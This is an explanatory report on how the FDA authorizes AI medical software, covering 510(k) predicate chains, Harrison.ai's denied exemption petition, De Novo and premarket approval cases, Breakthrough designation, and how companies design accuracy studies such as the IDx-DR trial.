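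Chains of AI devices also grow quickly. Almarie and colleagues found that the typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and that 137 of the 141 predicates had themselves been cleared through the 510(k) pathway. If reviewers accepted a drop of one percentage point in sensitivity (the share of real bleeds that the software flags) each time a new device cited the last, no single comparison would look alarming. But ten generations would lower sensitivity from 95% to 85%, in about 22 years at the typical pace.

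Defenders of the 510(k) reply that each new device must supply its own evidence. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro defended the standard as the right approach for most medical devices. For triage software the reply is fairly strong. The startup cannot rely on the accuracy of CuraRad-ICH or ContaCT, because the special controls require it to test its own software. The chain of predicates determines which rules apply, and the startup's own tests have to show that the software works. This also partly answers Kim's point that machine-learned models are statistical, so a resemblance between two products is weak evidence of how either will perform on new patients. Critics have a better case against device types whose rules require less testing.

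Even so, the triage regulation sets no minimum accuracy. Whether software is accurate enough depends on the predicate and the reviewers' judgment, so accuracy could gradually decline, as in the example above. None of these studies shows that this has happened. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because only 49 of the 168 FDA summaries that Almarie and colleagues read reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the software correctly does not flag).

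In September 2023, the FDA proposed to make predicate chains sounder by having companies choose better predicates. Under its draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, companies would look for predicates with no design-related recall. The draft is not in force, and the FDA's guidance agenda lists it as "under construction".

### Harrison.ai's petition

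Critics such as Kim think the 510(k) requires too little of AI companies. Harrison.ai, whose radiology software is available in more than 40 countries, thinks it requires too much repetition, so it petitioned the FDA for an exemption in October 2025. The FDA may grant such a petition if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness.

The FDA (2025) published the request for comment on December 29. It covered all four classifications in the table above. A company with a clearance for triage software could have used the exemption for another triage product. For the other three types, a clearance for any one would have been enough, so a company with a cleared detection product could have released a diagnostic one without review. Special controls and quality-system rules would still have applied. The company would also have had to monitor its product's performance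 after sale and sell only to sites that trained their staff to use it.

Under the exemption, the brain-bleed startup would still have needed a 510(k) for its first product. It could then have added others, such as an alert for blood clots in the lungs, without another submission. Competitors that already had a triage clearance could have done this as soon as the exemption took effect, so the exemption would have helped established companies before newcomers.

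Under the statute, a petition of this kind is granted automatically if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days of receiving it. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the filing date as October 22, which would have put the deadline around April 20, 2026.

Harrison.ai argued that American patients lack tools that patients elsewhere already have. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says its software can look for more than 100 findings on a scan at once, but its nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT. These are the company's own figures, and low use could have other causes, such as hospitals' unwillingness to pay. The gap between 100 findings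 and 13 is consistent with a company having to collect separate evidence for each finding.

Radiologists' organizations were wary. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) accepted that the petition identified real problems but opposed the exemption. It argued that success with mammograms does not show that a company can build a good lung-nodule detector, because the patients, images and ways of failing are all different. It also warned that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, because a missed finding looks like a normal result.

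The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed the petition nor opposed it outright, but listed changes it would want if the FDA granted it. It asked for a public summary of each exempt device, since the 510(k) summary would disappear, and for manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry that tracks accuracy. Its members feared that the work of checking products would shift to hospitals, which get no dedicated payment for it. Large hospitals might manage this work, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

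Accounts of the public comments differ. Carey reported that most of the more than 45 comments were against the petition. *Intelligence Brief March 2026* (2026), from Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, sorted 20 of them into six in favor, eight conditionally in favor and six against. The brief covers fewer than half of the comments, and conditional supporters like the American College of Radiology could be counted on either side.

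The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page response. Its main argument, much like RSNA's, was that one clearance is poor evidence about a company's next product. According to the Carey account, the agency reasoned that a company moving to a new disease needs different clinical expertise, a different way of collecting representative scans, and a new method for deciding the right answer for each scan. The petition would have let manufacturers judge the risk of their own devices and choose matching monitoring plans, without giving the FDA a way to evaluate those plans.

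The FDA also rejected Harrison.ai's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. When the agency considers an exemption, one factor it weighs is how easily users can spot a harmful change. The FDA replied that nobody may know whether the software was right about a particular patient until after it has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Harrison.ai's argument is stronger for brain bleeds, which a radiologist can usually see on the scan. But if the software fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist may see it only after the patient has waited in the ordinary queue.

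The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans for some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai answered that these plans do not change the amount of evidence required, which it saw as the central problem. The FDA had also reported that every submission under one product code had gone on hold. Harrison.ai interpreted this statistic differently, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the agency should reconsider what it expects of them.

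The figure, as Carey reports it, covers devices that the FDA eventually cleared, so it shows that reviewers found problems with the testing but not that they kept a bad product off the market. It also doesn't show whether companies improved their software during the hold or only their paperwork. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 510(k) is a formality, and it weakens the petition's premise that an earlier clearance makes the next review unnecessary.

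Harrison.ai also raised the problem of companies dropping findings or narrowing their claims to get through review. The FDA counts withdrawn and refused submissions, but it does not systematically track these changes. If the brain-bleed startup gave up on detecting small bleeds after a discouraging meeting with reviewers and then got clearance for the rest, the FDA's records would show only the clearance.

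## De Novo classification and premarket approval

If a startup cannot name a predicate for its product, it must either use a De Novo request to persuade the FDA to move the product out of Class III or obtain premarket approval.

### What makes a device novel

The FDA considers a device novel if no legally marketed device can serve as its predicate. According to NIH's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023), a device may lack a predicate because of a difference in intended use, technology, or both.

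A fairly simple program can be novel in this sense if nobody has obtained authorization for its purpose. For example, Viz.ai's stroke software, ContaCT, traced the large vessels on a scan, measured how far the contrast dye extended along them and sent an alert if the length fell below a fixed threshold of 60 millimeters. Original engineering does not make a device novel, so if the brain-bleed startup invented a new kind of neural network, CuraRad-ICH would probably still be a valid predicate.

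A device's novelty is also separate from its risk. A harmless device may have no predicate, and a new mechanical heart valve needs premarket approval no matter how closely it resembles older ones.

Suppose the startup also wants to sell software that predicts which small bleeds will grow overnight. Because forecasting is a different use from triage, the startup would have to search for another predicate. If it found none, it would probably need a De Novo grant.

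### What a De Novo request must show

A company can file a De Novo request after the FDA rejects its 510(k) for a reason that puts the device in Class III, such as a new intended use. Since 2012 it has also been able to file directly if it concludes that there is no predicate. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* recommends asking for feedback through a Pre-Submission before filing.

The binding rule, FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), sets out what a request must contain. The company must describe its search for a predicate, list the most similar device types, and explain how its product differs from them. It must recommend Class I or Class II. If it recommends Class II, it must also draft the special controls, and for each probable risk it must name a measure to reduce it.

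A De Novo device has no predicate, so the FDA judges it on its own evidence. The company must show that, with the controls in place, the probable benefit to health outweighs the probable harm. The rule does not require a clinical trial for every device. If the company relies mainly on data from one investigator at one site, it must explain why the results would apply to the intended patients. It must also disclose published reports that bear on safety or effectiveness, including unfavorable ones.

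The FDA can decline a De Novo request if the data are too weak, or if it has already classified that type of device. It can also decline if the company makes significant unrequested changes to the device's technology or indications during the review, so a startup should freeze its model before it files. After a refusal, the device stays in Class III, and the company can apply for premarket approval or collect more data and file a new request.

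If the FDA grants the request, it writes a new classification regulation for the device type, usually with special controls. It also publishes a summary of the evidence, partly to show later companies what kind of information they will need. The first company therefore pays to work out what the FDA wants, and its competitors can learn this from the published summary.

The first company's design can also shape the regulation. In February 2023 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Caption Health, whose software estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The request included a plan for future changes to the software. The FDA wrote such a plan into the definition of the device type, so a competitor whose measuring software has no change plan does not fit that type.

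Under the 2021 rule, the FDA must publish a notice of each new classification within 30 days. It published the order for Caption Health's device type on June 17, 2026, more than three years after the grant. The classification took effect on the day of the grant, so competitors did not have to wait for publication. But a startup that searched only the Code of Federal Regulations in 2025 would have missed it and might have prepared a De Novo request for a device type that already existed.

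### Viz.ai's stroke software

Viz.ai filed its De Novo request for ContaCT in September 2017, and the FDA granted it in February 2018. The software examines CT angiograms (scans taken after an injection of contrast dye) and sends alerts to a stroke specialist's phone. The specialist can preview the images there but must read them on a proper workstation before deciding on treatment.

Seven months earlier, the FDA had granted a De Novo request for AI software that helps diagnose breast lesions, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Viz.ai's stroke detection software*. That product could not be ContaCT's predicate because it was meant to help a radiologist interpret an abnormality. ContaCT was meant to bring in a specialist sooner, while the radiologist read the scan as usual.

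According to the FDA's 2018 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073*, Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two American sites. About half of the scans showed a blockage, as judged by neuroradiologists, with another neuroradiologist settling disagreements. The software flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and correctly left 89.6% of the others unflagged (83.7% to 93.9%). The FDA removed Viz.ai's accuracy targets from the public version, so competitors can see which results were good enough but not the lowest results the FDA would have accepted.

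Viz.ai also measured how long specialists waited to hear about a blockage. The average was 7.3 minutes with ContaCT and 58.7 minutes in ordinary practice, and the software was faster in 42 of 44 cases.

Those 44 cases were a favorable sample because they included only blockages that ContaCT had caught and for which a radiologist had recorded the time of the call to the specialist. The FDA acknowledged the possible bias but judged the 51-minute gap too large for the bias to explain.

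Nobody measured whether patients did better, so the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average. At that rate, notifying the specialist 51 minutes earlier would add about seven months, but only if treatment also started 51 minutes earlier. The agency noted that getting the specialist to the patient was up to the local health system.

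ContaCT missed about one blockage in eight. The FDA reasoned that these patients would be no worse off, because a radiologist would still read their scans in the usual way. It did not require a study of doctors using the software, since the only output was an alert. The low risk therefore depended on the limited job Viz.ai had chosen for its product. If software instead cleared scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, a blockage it missed could go unseen.

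The special controls closely follow this evidence. Their example of effective triage is faster review of urgent scans, much like what Viz.ai had measured. In its decision summary, the FDA labeled parts of the company's submission with the special control each satisfied.

Viz.ai itself used the 510(k) route that its De Novo grant had opened. The FDA cleared its brain-bleed product, Viz ICH, in March 2020, less than a month before it cleared CuraRad-ICH. In 2022 Viz.ai obtained clearance for a version of its stroke software, citing ContaCT as the predicate.

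### How often later products reuse a De Novo classification

Alshahrani found that the 40 De Novo grants on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices each created a different product code. The FDA later cleared other submissions under 22 of those codes. These 181 clearances made up 11.7% of all 510(k) clearances on the list, and 147 of them were under six codes.

| Software that received the De Novo grant | Year | Product code | Later 510(k) clearances |
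|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to suspected blocked brain arteries | 2018 | QAS | 85 |
| Diagnostic aid for breast MRI | 2017 | POK | 21 |
| Polyp detection during colonoscopy | 2021 | QNP | 19 |
| Detection of wrist fractures on X-rays | 2018 | QBS | 9 |
| Guidance for taking heart ultrasound images | 2020 | QJU | 7 |
| Camera-based measurement of vital signs | 2021 | QME | 6 |

The figure of 22 out of 40 understates how often companies reuse a classification, because many of the grants are recent. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 had led to later clearances by mid-2026, compared with 6 of the 21 made since.

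These figures show that companies often use the 510(k) route that a De Novo grant opens. They are weaker evidence that competitors copy the first product, because the 181 clearances include new versions and new products from the company that received the original grant. The 85 clearances under QAS came from 27 manufacturer groups, many of them competitors, but one company can account for many clearances. Aidoc, for example, gets its triage software cleared for one finding after another.

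A shared product code also doesn't show that one company took an idea from another, or even that it cited the De Novo device as its predicate. Several firms may have been working on stroke or brain-bleed software before 2018, and some might have filed their own De Novo requests if Viz.ai had not filed first. The count can also miss followers, because the triage regulation covers the code QFM as well, and Alshahrani counted only clearances under the code that the De Novo grant created.

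### When a device needs premarket approval

The FDA keeps a device in Class III if the agency lacks enough information to show that general and special controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective, and the device supports or sustains life, is substantially important in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device also needs premarket approval if it belongs to a type for which the FDA already requires it.

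Perimeter Medical Imaging AI, a Toronto company, took this route with its Claire system. When a surgeon removes a breast tumor, cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, known as a positive margin, suggest that some cancer remains in the patient. Pathologists usually find these cells after surgery, so the patient may need a second operation. Claire scans the tissue with near-infrared light in the operating room, and an AI model marks suspicious areas so that the surgeon can remove more tissue during the same operation.

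FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2026) describes a trial at 11 sites. The main analysis covered 206 women whose surgeons finished the standard operation and then used Claire. The number of women with at least one positive margin fell from 35 after the standard operation to 28 after Claire, a reduction of 3.4 percentage points. The trial's target was to show a reduction of more than one percentage point.

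Claire's benefit was modest. Surgeons using it found only 16 of the 65 diseased margins that the standard operation had left. They also removed healthy tissue unnecessarily from about a third of the women, though the FDA found no sign that this harmed them. The trial did not show that fewer women needed another operation, and the FDA wrote only that the device could potentially reduce that number. Perimeter had updated its AI model partway through the trial, as planned, so the 165 patients from the earlier stage did not count toward the main result. A startup that expects to improve its model during a trial has to pay for such extra patients.

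Premarket approval also brings obligations that continue after sales begin. The FDA (2026) approved Claire on condition that Perimeter submit annual reports that include the number of devices sold, which helps the agency judge how common any problems are. Perimeter must submit a supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the change falls within its authorized change plan. The FDA can withdraw the approval if Perimeter breaks these conditions. Before approving Claire, the agency inspected Perimeter's manufacturing facilities and confirmed that they met its quality rules.

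### Why so few AI devices take this route

The FDA's list includes only 21 premarket approvals, and four of those are supplements to earlier approvals. The number is low probably mainly because most AI software assists a clinician who still makes the decision, so the FDA can usually treat it as moderate-risk. Companies have an incentive to keep their products in that category by claiming less for them.

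RAPS's *FDA classifies three radiology devices* describes a January 2020 order that lowered certain detection software from Class III to Class II. The order covered software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays, according to Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. Before then, a startup would have needed premarket approval for the mammogram software.

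Predicates have also accumulated over time. Alshahrani found that De Novo grants and premarket approvals made up 26.2% of entries before 2016 but only 2.9% since the start of 2023. The two pathways account for 1.5% of radiology entries and 11.2% of entries in other specialties. The first radiology AI device on the list dates from 1998, so radiology developers have had longer to accumulate predicates. But the list does not record risk class, so these figures can't separate the effect of available predicates from the effect of lower risk.

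### Breakthrough Device designation

A company can ask the FDA to designate its device a Breakthrough Device, whichever of the three routes it plans to use. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiovascular device approvals continue to lead the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program* lists four further conditions, at least one of which the device must also meet: it uses breakthrough technology, it has no approved alternative, it offers significant advantages over existing alternatives, or its availability is in patients' best interest.

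The brain-bleed startup would easily meet the disease requirement. It would have more trouble showing that its software makes diagnosis more effective, because hospitals can already buy several similar products. It would need evidence of a significant advantage, such as catching small bleeds that those products miss.

Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with reviewers before it files. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the company can hold "sprint" discussions on particular problems, discuss its data collection plan, and seek the agency's agreement on a clinical study design. The FDA also prioritizes its submissions. For a startup, agreement on a study design may be the most valuable of these benefits, since a badly designed trial can use up most of its money.

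Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026) warns that closer FDA involvement can lead to stricter demands for evidence that small companies may struggle to pay for. Preparing a Breakthrough designation request also takes time and money, and the device must already be past the concept stage.

A designated device must still meet the usual standards for authorization before the company can sell it. By June 30, 2026, the FDA had designated 1,320 devices and authorized 210 of them for the designated use, or about 16%. Many of the rest are still in development, so this figure is not a success rate. The agency generally keeps a designation confidential until it authorizes the device, so until then the public usually learns of it only if the company announces it.

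A Breakthrough Device can also be substantially equivalent to an older product, since it can help patients more than existing products do while sharing a predicate's intended use and raising no different safety questions. The FDA's list of authorized Breakthrough Devices includes 510(k) clearances for a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health and for triage software from Aidoc. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) notes that a 510(k) typically does not require clinical trials, and that recalls have affected about one in ten authorized Breakthrough Devices. Without a recall rate for similar devices outside the program, it is hard to tell whether that is high.

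Perimeter received its designation for Claire in April 2021, before the main trial enrolled its first patient. It could not sell the device in the United States until March 2026.

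## Proving that the software works

A startup has to show the FDA how well its software performs, whichever route it takes to market. How much evidence it needs depends mostly on what the software does. Some software that alerts doctors to brain bleeds received FDA clearance after tests on a few hundred stored scans. IDx-DR, which detects a diabetic eye disease without a doctor checking the result, was tested in a study of 900 patients in primary care clinics.

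### Five kinds of study

| Kind of study | Question it answers | What the brain-bleed startup would do |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validation | Does the software process its input correctly and consistently? | Run the same scans repeatedly, and run scans from every supported scanner |
| Standalone performance | How often is the software right, with no clinician involved? | Compare its alerts with expert readings of the same scans |
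| Reader study | Are clinicians more accurate with the software than without it? | Have radiologists read the same scans with and without it |
| Prospective study | Does the software perform as well on new patients in ordinary practice? | Install it in hospitals and follow every patient who gets a head CT |
| Patient-outcome trial | Do patients end up healthier? | Switch the alerts on for some patients at random, then compare deaths and disability |

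A study can be both standalone and prospective, as the IDx-DR study was. "Standalone" describes what researchers measure, and "prospective" describes when they select the patients. A retrospective study uses archived scans, while a prospective one enrolls patients before anyone knows their results.

IDx, the company behind IDx-DR, also ran a small analytical test of the software's consistency. Three operators using two cameras photographed the eyes of 24 people ten times each. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. The test did not show whether those answers were correct, so IDx still had to test that.

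Reader studies are mainly for software that marks or characterizes abnormalities. Typically, a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the eCFR requires the readers to match the intended users in training, certification and experience. A company that plans to sell to emergency physicians therefore can't rely on a panel of neuroradiologists. FDA's guidance on such studies for detection software, *Computer Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device*, does not apply to triage software. The brain-bleed startup can probably avoid a reader study as long as its product only sends alerts.

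### Measuring accuracy

A company has to report both sensitivity (the share of bleeds flagged) and specificity (the share of bleed-free scans left unflagged), because software that flagged every scan would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. According to *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a confirmatory study usually has a minimum for each measure, set in advance, and succeeds only if both results beat their minimums.

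The startup's model gives each scan a score, and the company chooses the cutoff above which the software sends an alert. Lowering the cutoff catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Companies often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. The AUC summarizes the model's performance across all cutoffs, but hospitals use the software only at the cutoff the company chose.

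To calculate any of these figures, the company needs a reference standard, the best available answer for each scan. For Harrison.ai's stroke-triage software, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, two US board-certified specialists set the reference, and a third settled disagreements. Such a panel can be wrong, and it sees only the images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a study of brain-bleed software in an emergency department, used a fuller standard, in which two radiologists reviewed each scan again along with the patient's record and final diagnosis.

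The choice of standard can greatly change the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded the same patients' images under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one and 68% under the other. The company must also decide which cases count as disease. Harrison.ai counts only strokes that have damaged at least 5 milliliters of brain tissue, and its label warns that specificity may fall in patients with smaller ones, presumably because an alert for a smaller stroke counts as a false alarm. The brain-bleed startup should decide the smallest bleed it promises to detect before anyone scores the test, since excluding tiny bleeds afterwards would raise its sensitivity without improving the software.

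### How many scans the startup needs

Suppose the software flags 9 of 10 scans that show a bleed. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but a test this small could easily be far off. The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from about 60% to 98%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. Companies usually plan their studies so that the lower end of the interval, called the lower confidence bound, will exceed a preset minimum.

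The FDA's summaries do not always disclose the minimum performance required, but the one for Scaida BrainCT-ICH does. The FDA cleared this brain-bleed triage software from mlHealth 360 in November 2025. The company tested it on 294 stored scans from three American institutions, and 63.9% of the scans showed a bleed. Sensitivity was 86.7% (95% interval 81.1% to 90.8%) and specificity was 88.7% (81.2% to 93.4%). Both lower bounds had to exceed 80%, and both narrowly did. By the same calculation, two more missed bleeds would have pushed the lower bound for sensitivity below 80%, and two more false alarms would have done the same for specificity.

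The startup might set itself the same minimum. Say that its software's true sensitivity is 90% and that it wants an 80% chance, or "power", of passing. With a two-sided 95% interval, the usual normal approximation gives the number of scans with a bleed:

n = [1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 108

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator is the square of the gap between the true value and the minimum. With 108 bleeds, the software has to flag at least 95 to pass. Even though its true sensitivity is well above the minimum, it has about a one-in-five chance of failing by chance alone.

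The gap matters more than anything else in the formula. If the true sensitivity is 85%, the startup needs about 471 scans with a bleed, more than four times as many. A startup that overestimates its model's sensitivity by five percentage points will run a study that is much too small. It also needs enough cases from each subgroup that the triage regulation covers. Of mlHealth 360's 294 scans, 29 (9.9%) came from Siemens scanners. If 19 of those showed a bleed and the software caught 17, the confidence interval for sensitivity on Siemens scanners would run from about 69% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use to a hospital that has them.

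Most patients who have a head CT are not bleeding. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates the total number of patients needed by dividing the number of cases needed by the share of patients who have the condition. If 5% of scans show a bleed, the startup needs about 2,160 consecutive patients to find 108 bleeds. If the software's true sensitivity is 85%, the startup would need about 9,420 patients.

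### Enriched test sets

A company can avoid this by building an enriched test set, which has a much higher share of positive cases than a hospital would see. The startup could take 108 scans with a bleed and 108 without from hospital archives. That would also be enough scans to test specificity, if it expected the same 90% and set the same 80% minimum. With three experts reading each scan, the enriched set takes 648 readings, compared with 6,480 for the consecutive series. The archive scans also already exist, though the startup needs permission to use them.

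Enrichment raises the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It doesn't by itself change sensitivity, which is measured only in patients with bleeds, or specificity, which is measured only in patients without them. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of the startup's alerts would be correct on the half-and-half test set. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, the software would flag 45 of the 50 bleeds and raise 95 false alarms, so only 32% of its alerts would be correct.

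CuraCloud, whose CuraRad-ICH could serve as the startup's predicate, did this calculation in its submission. On 213 scans with a bleed and 175 without, CuraRad-ICH had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.1%. The FDA summary in Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH* gives a positive predictive value of 70% if 15% of patients have a bleed and 11.8% if only 1% do. In the emergency department study mentioned above, 52 of 435 consecutive scans showed a bleed. The software in that study caught 51 of the 52, but 39 of its 90 alerts were false.

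The more serious bias comes from how the company picks its cases. If it searches old radiology reports for the word "hemorrhage", it leaves out the bleeds that radiologists missed, which are probably harder for software to detect too. If the bleeds are mostly large and the comparison scans come from healthy young people, sensitivity and specificity will be higher in the test than in a hospital. Statisticians call this spectrum bias. Leaving out blurred or incomplete scans has a similar effect.

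In the eCFR, the regulation for software that both detects and diagnoses requires a test set that is representative of typical patients. The company may enrich the test set only to get enough cases from important subgroups. The triage regulation does not limit enrichment in this way.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR analyzes photographs taken in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

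*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's decision. IDx paid for the study, and some of the team worked with the company. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider and more detailed images with another camera. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's results.

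An outside firm locked IDx's software before the study began and kept the results from the company until the end, so IDx could not tune its product to them. IDx had also discussed the performance thresholds with the FDA beforehand.

| Measure | Value the trial had to rule out | Performance threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
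| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The paper reports that the system exceeded both thresholds. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but the lower bound was not, so the true value could be somewhat below 85%. The trial formally tested whether a sensitivity of 75% could be ruled out, and it was. The result for specificity is stronger, because even the lower bound is well above 82.5%. IDx planned for 149 participants with the disease, the number the formula for the brain-bleed startup gives for a minimum of 75%, a true sensitivity of 85% and 85% power.

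Of the participants, 819 had both a software result and a completed expert grading. The software identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Halfway through, to find enough cases, the researchers had begun recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who made up 101 of the 198. A correction planned in advance to keep these extra patients from distorting specificity raised it slightly, from 89.5% to 90.7%.

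Missing results often make a product look better than it is in studies like this. Abràmoff and colleagues tested for this by recalculating the results as if the software had been wrong about every participant who lacked a completed expert grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above 75%. The software gave no answer for another 33 participants because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the original sensitivity to about 83%. That count is harsh, because the label tells clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

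A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop of about ten points. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same photographs that the software analyzed, so neither could detect swelling that only a better camera would show. The clinic staff also took poorer pictures than professionals, and the study enrolled patients as they came. The brain-bleed startup will have less trouble with image quality, because trained technologists will take its CT scans anyway, but it faces the other problems in full.

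### What companies disclosed about their evidence

Few authorized devices have public evidence of this quality. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the decision summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023.

| Item | Summaries that reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
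| Study design | 368 (53.3%) | 149 comparative, 95 cross-sectional, 63 case-control, 55 cohort, 6 randomized trials |
| Timing | 305 (44.1%) | 252 retrospective, 49 prospective, 4 both |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) | Median 300; middle half between 135 and 700 |
| Number of sites | 127 (18.4%) | Median 4 |
| Participants' demographics | 31 (4.5%) | In 13 of the 31, fewer than 20% belonged to a racial or ethnic minority |
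| Patient outcomes | 3 (0.4%) | Measures such as vital signs and survival |

The six devices tested in randomized trials were 1.6% of those with a stated study design, and under 1% of all 691. Disclosure has improved in some respects. Summaries compared performance across groups such as men and women for 19.3% of devices authorized since 2021, up from 2.5% before. Lin and colleagues found no change in the share of prospective studies.

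In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, although their table lists four as retrospective. Twelve had posted results. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health in 28 of the 34, a process such as workflow in three, and something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function, in the other three. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

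Both studies count public records, so they are better evidence about disclosure than about testing. The FDA sees more than it publishes, and a triage company must submit accuracy results even if the public summary omits them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through identifiers in the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open. They would therefore have missed trials that the company never mentioned there or that began after clearance. They also ran an automated search of published papers for patient outcomes, but did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Neither count provides much information about small accuracy studies that companies did well but kept private.

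The figure of 3 out of 1,357 also has a misleading denominator, because it includes CT and MR machines whose AI sharpens the picture or speeds up the scan. Nobody would normally run a trial that measures deaths for a feature like that. The count of 3 would exclude the IDx-DR trial, because it measured accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count trials for devices without AI, so their study can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway.

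Still, missing records could not plausibly explain most of the gap. A company with a good outcome trial has good reason to publicize it, since hospitals and insurers would want to see it. The most likely explanation is that companies rarely run such trials, mainly because the FDA rarely asks for them. For triage software, a company can show equivalence to its predicate with an accuracy test. In its summary for mlHealth 360, the company reports that it conducted no clinical tests and lists the accuracy study under non-clinical ones.

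### Whether the FDA should ask for proof of benefit

Accurate software improves health only if several other things happen. For brain-bleed software, a radiologist has to open the flagged scan sooner, the hospital has to treat the patient sooner, and earlier treatment has to help. The FDA accepted this kind of argument for ContaCT and later for IDx-DR, although nobody measured whether participants in the IDx-DR study kept their sight. The agency reasoned that finding retinopathy earlier could allow treatment that saves sight, and that a patient the software missed would probably have another chance at diagnosis, because the disease progresses slowly and doctors recommend repeat screening.

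That argument is sound for retinopathy, where there is good evidence that early detection helps. Abràmoff and colleagues noted that there is no such evidence for glaucoma and many other eye diseases, and gave this as a reason for not testing their software on them. Accurately detecting a condition that doctors can't usefully treat early might not help patients, or might lead to unnecessary procedures.

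The benefit of triage software depends first on radiologists opening flagged scans sooner, which doesn't always happen. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes two studies that measured this for brain bleeds. In one, the median wait for a report on non-urgent scans that the software flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. In the other, the average wait for flagged scans fell from 674 minutes to 70 for outpatients, but only from 390 to 352 for inpatients. The wait for emergency patients did not change significantly, probably because radiologists were already reading their scans first. A startup's best customers may therefore be hospitals where an outpatient scan with an unsuspected bleed can wait hours to be read, rather than emergency departments.

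False alarms also take up radiologists' time. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a false alarm added 1 minute 14 seconds to the median reading time, and the researchers doubted that the software was worth using where there are many scans and bleeds are rare. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts in an ordinary emergency department are false, but considers this manageable because a false alarm only brings forward a scan that a radiologist would read anyway. At the startup's assumed accuracy, 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients would take about two hours of radiologists' time, and 45 patients with a bleed would move up the queue. That is worth the time if those patients would otherwise have waited for hours, but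 not if their scans would have been read immediately.

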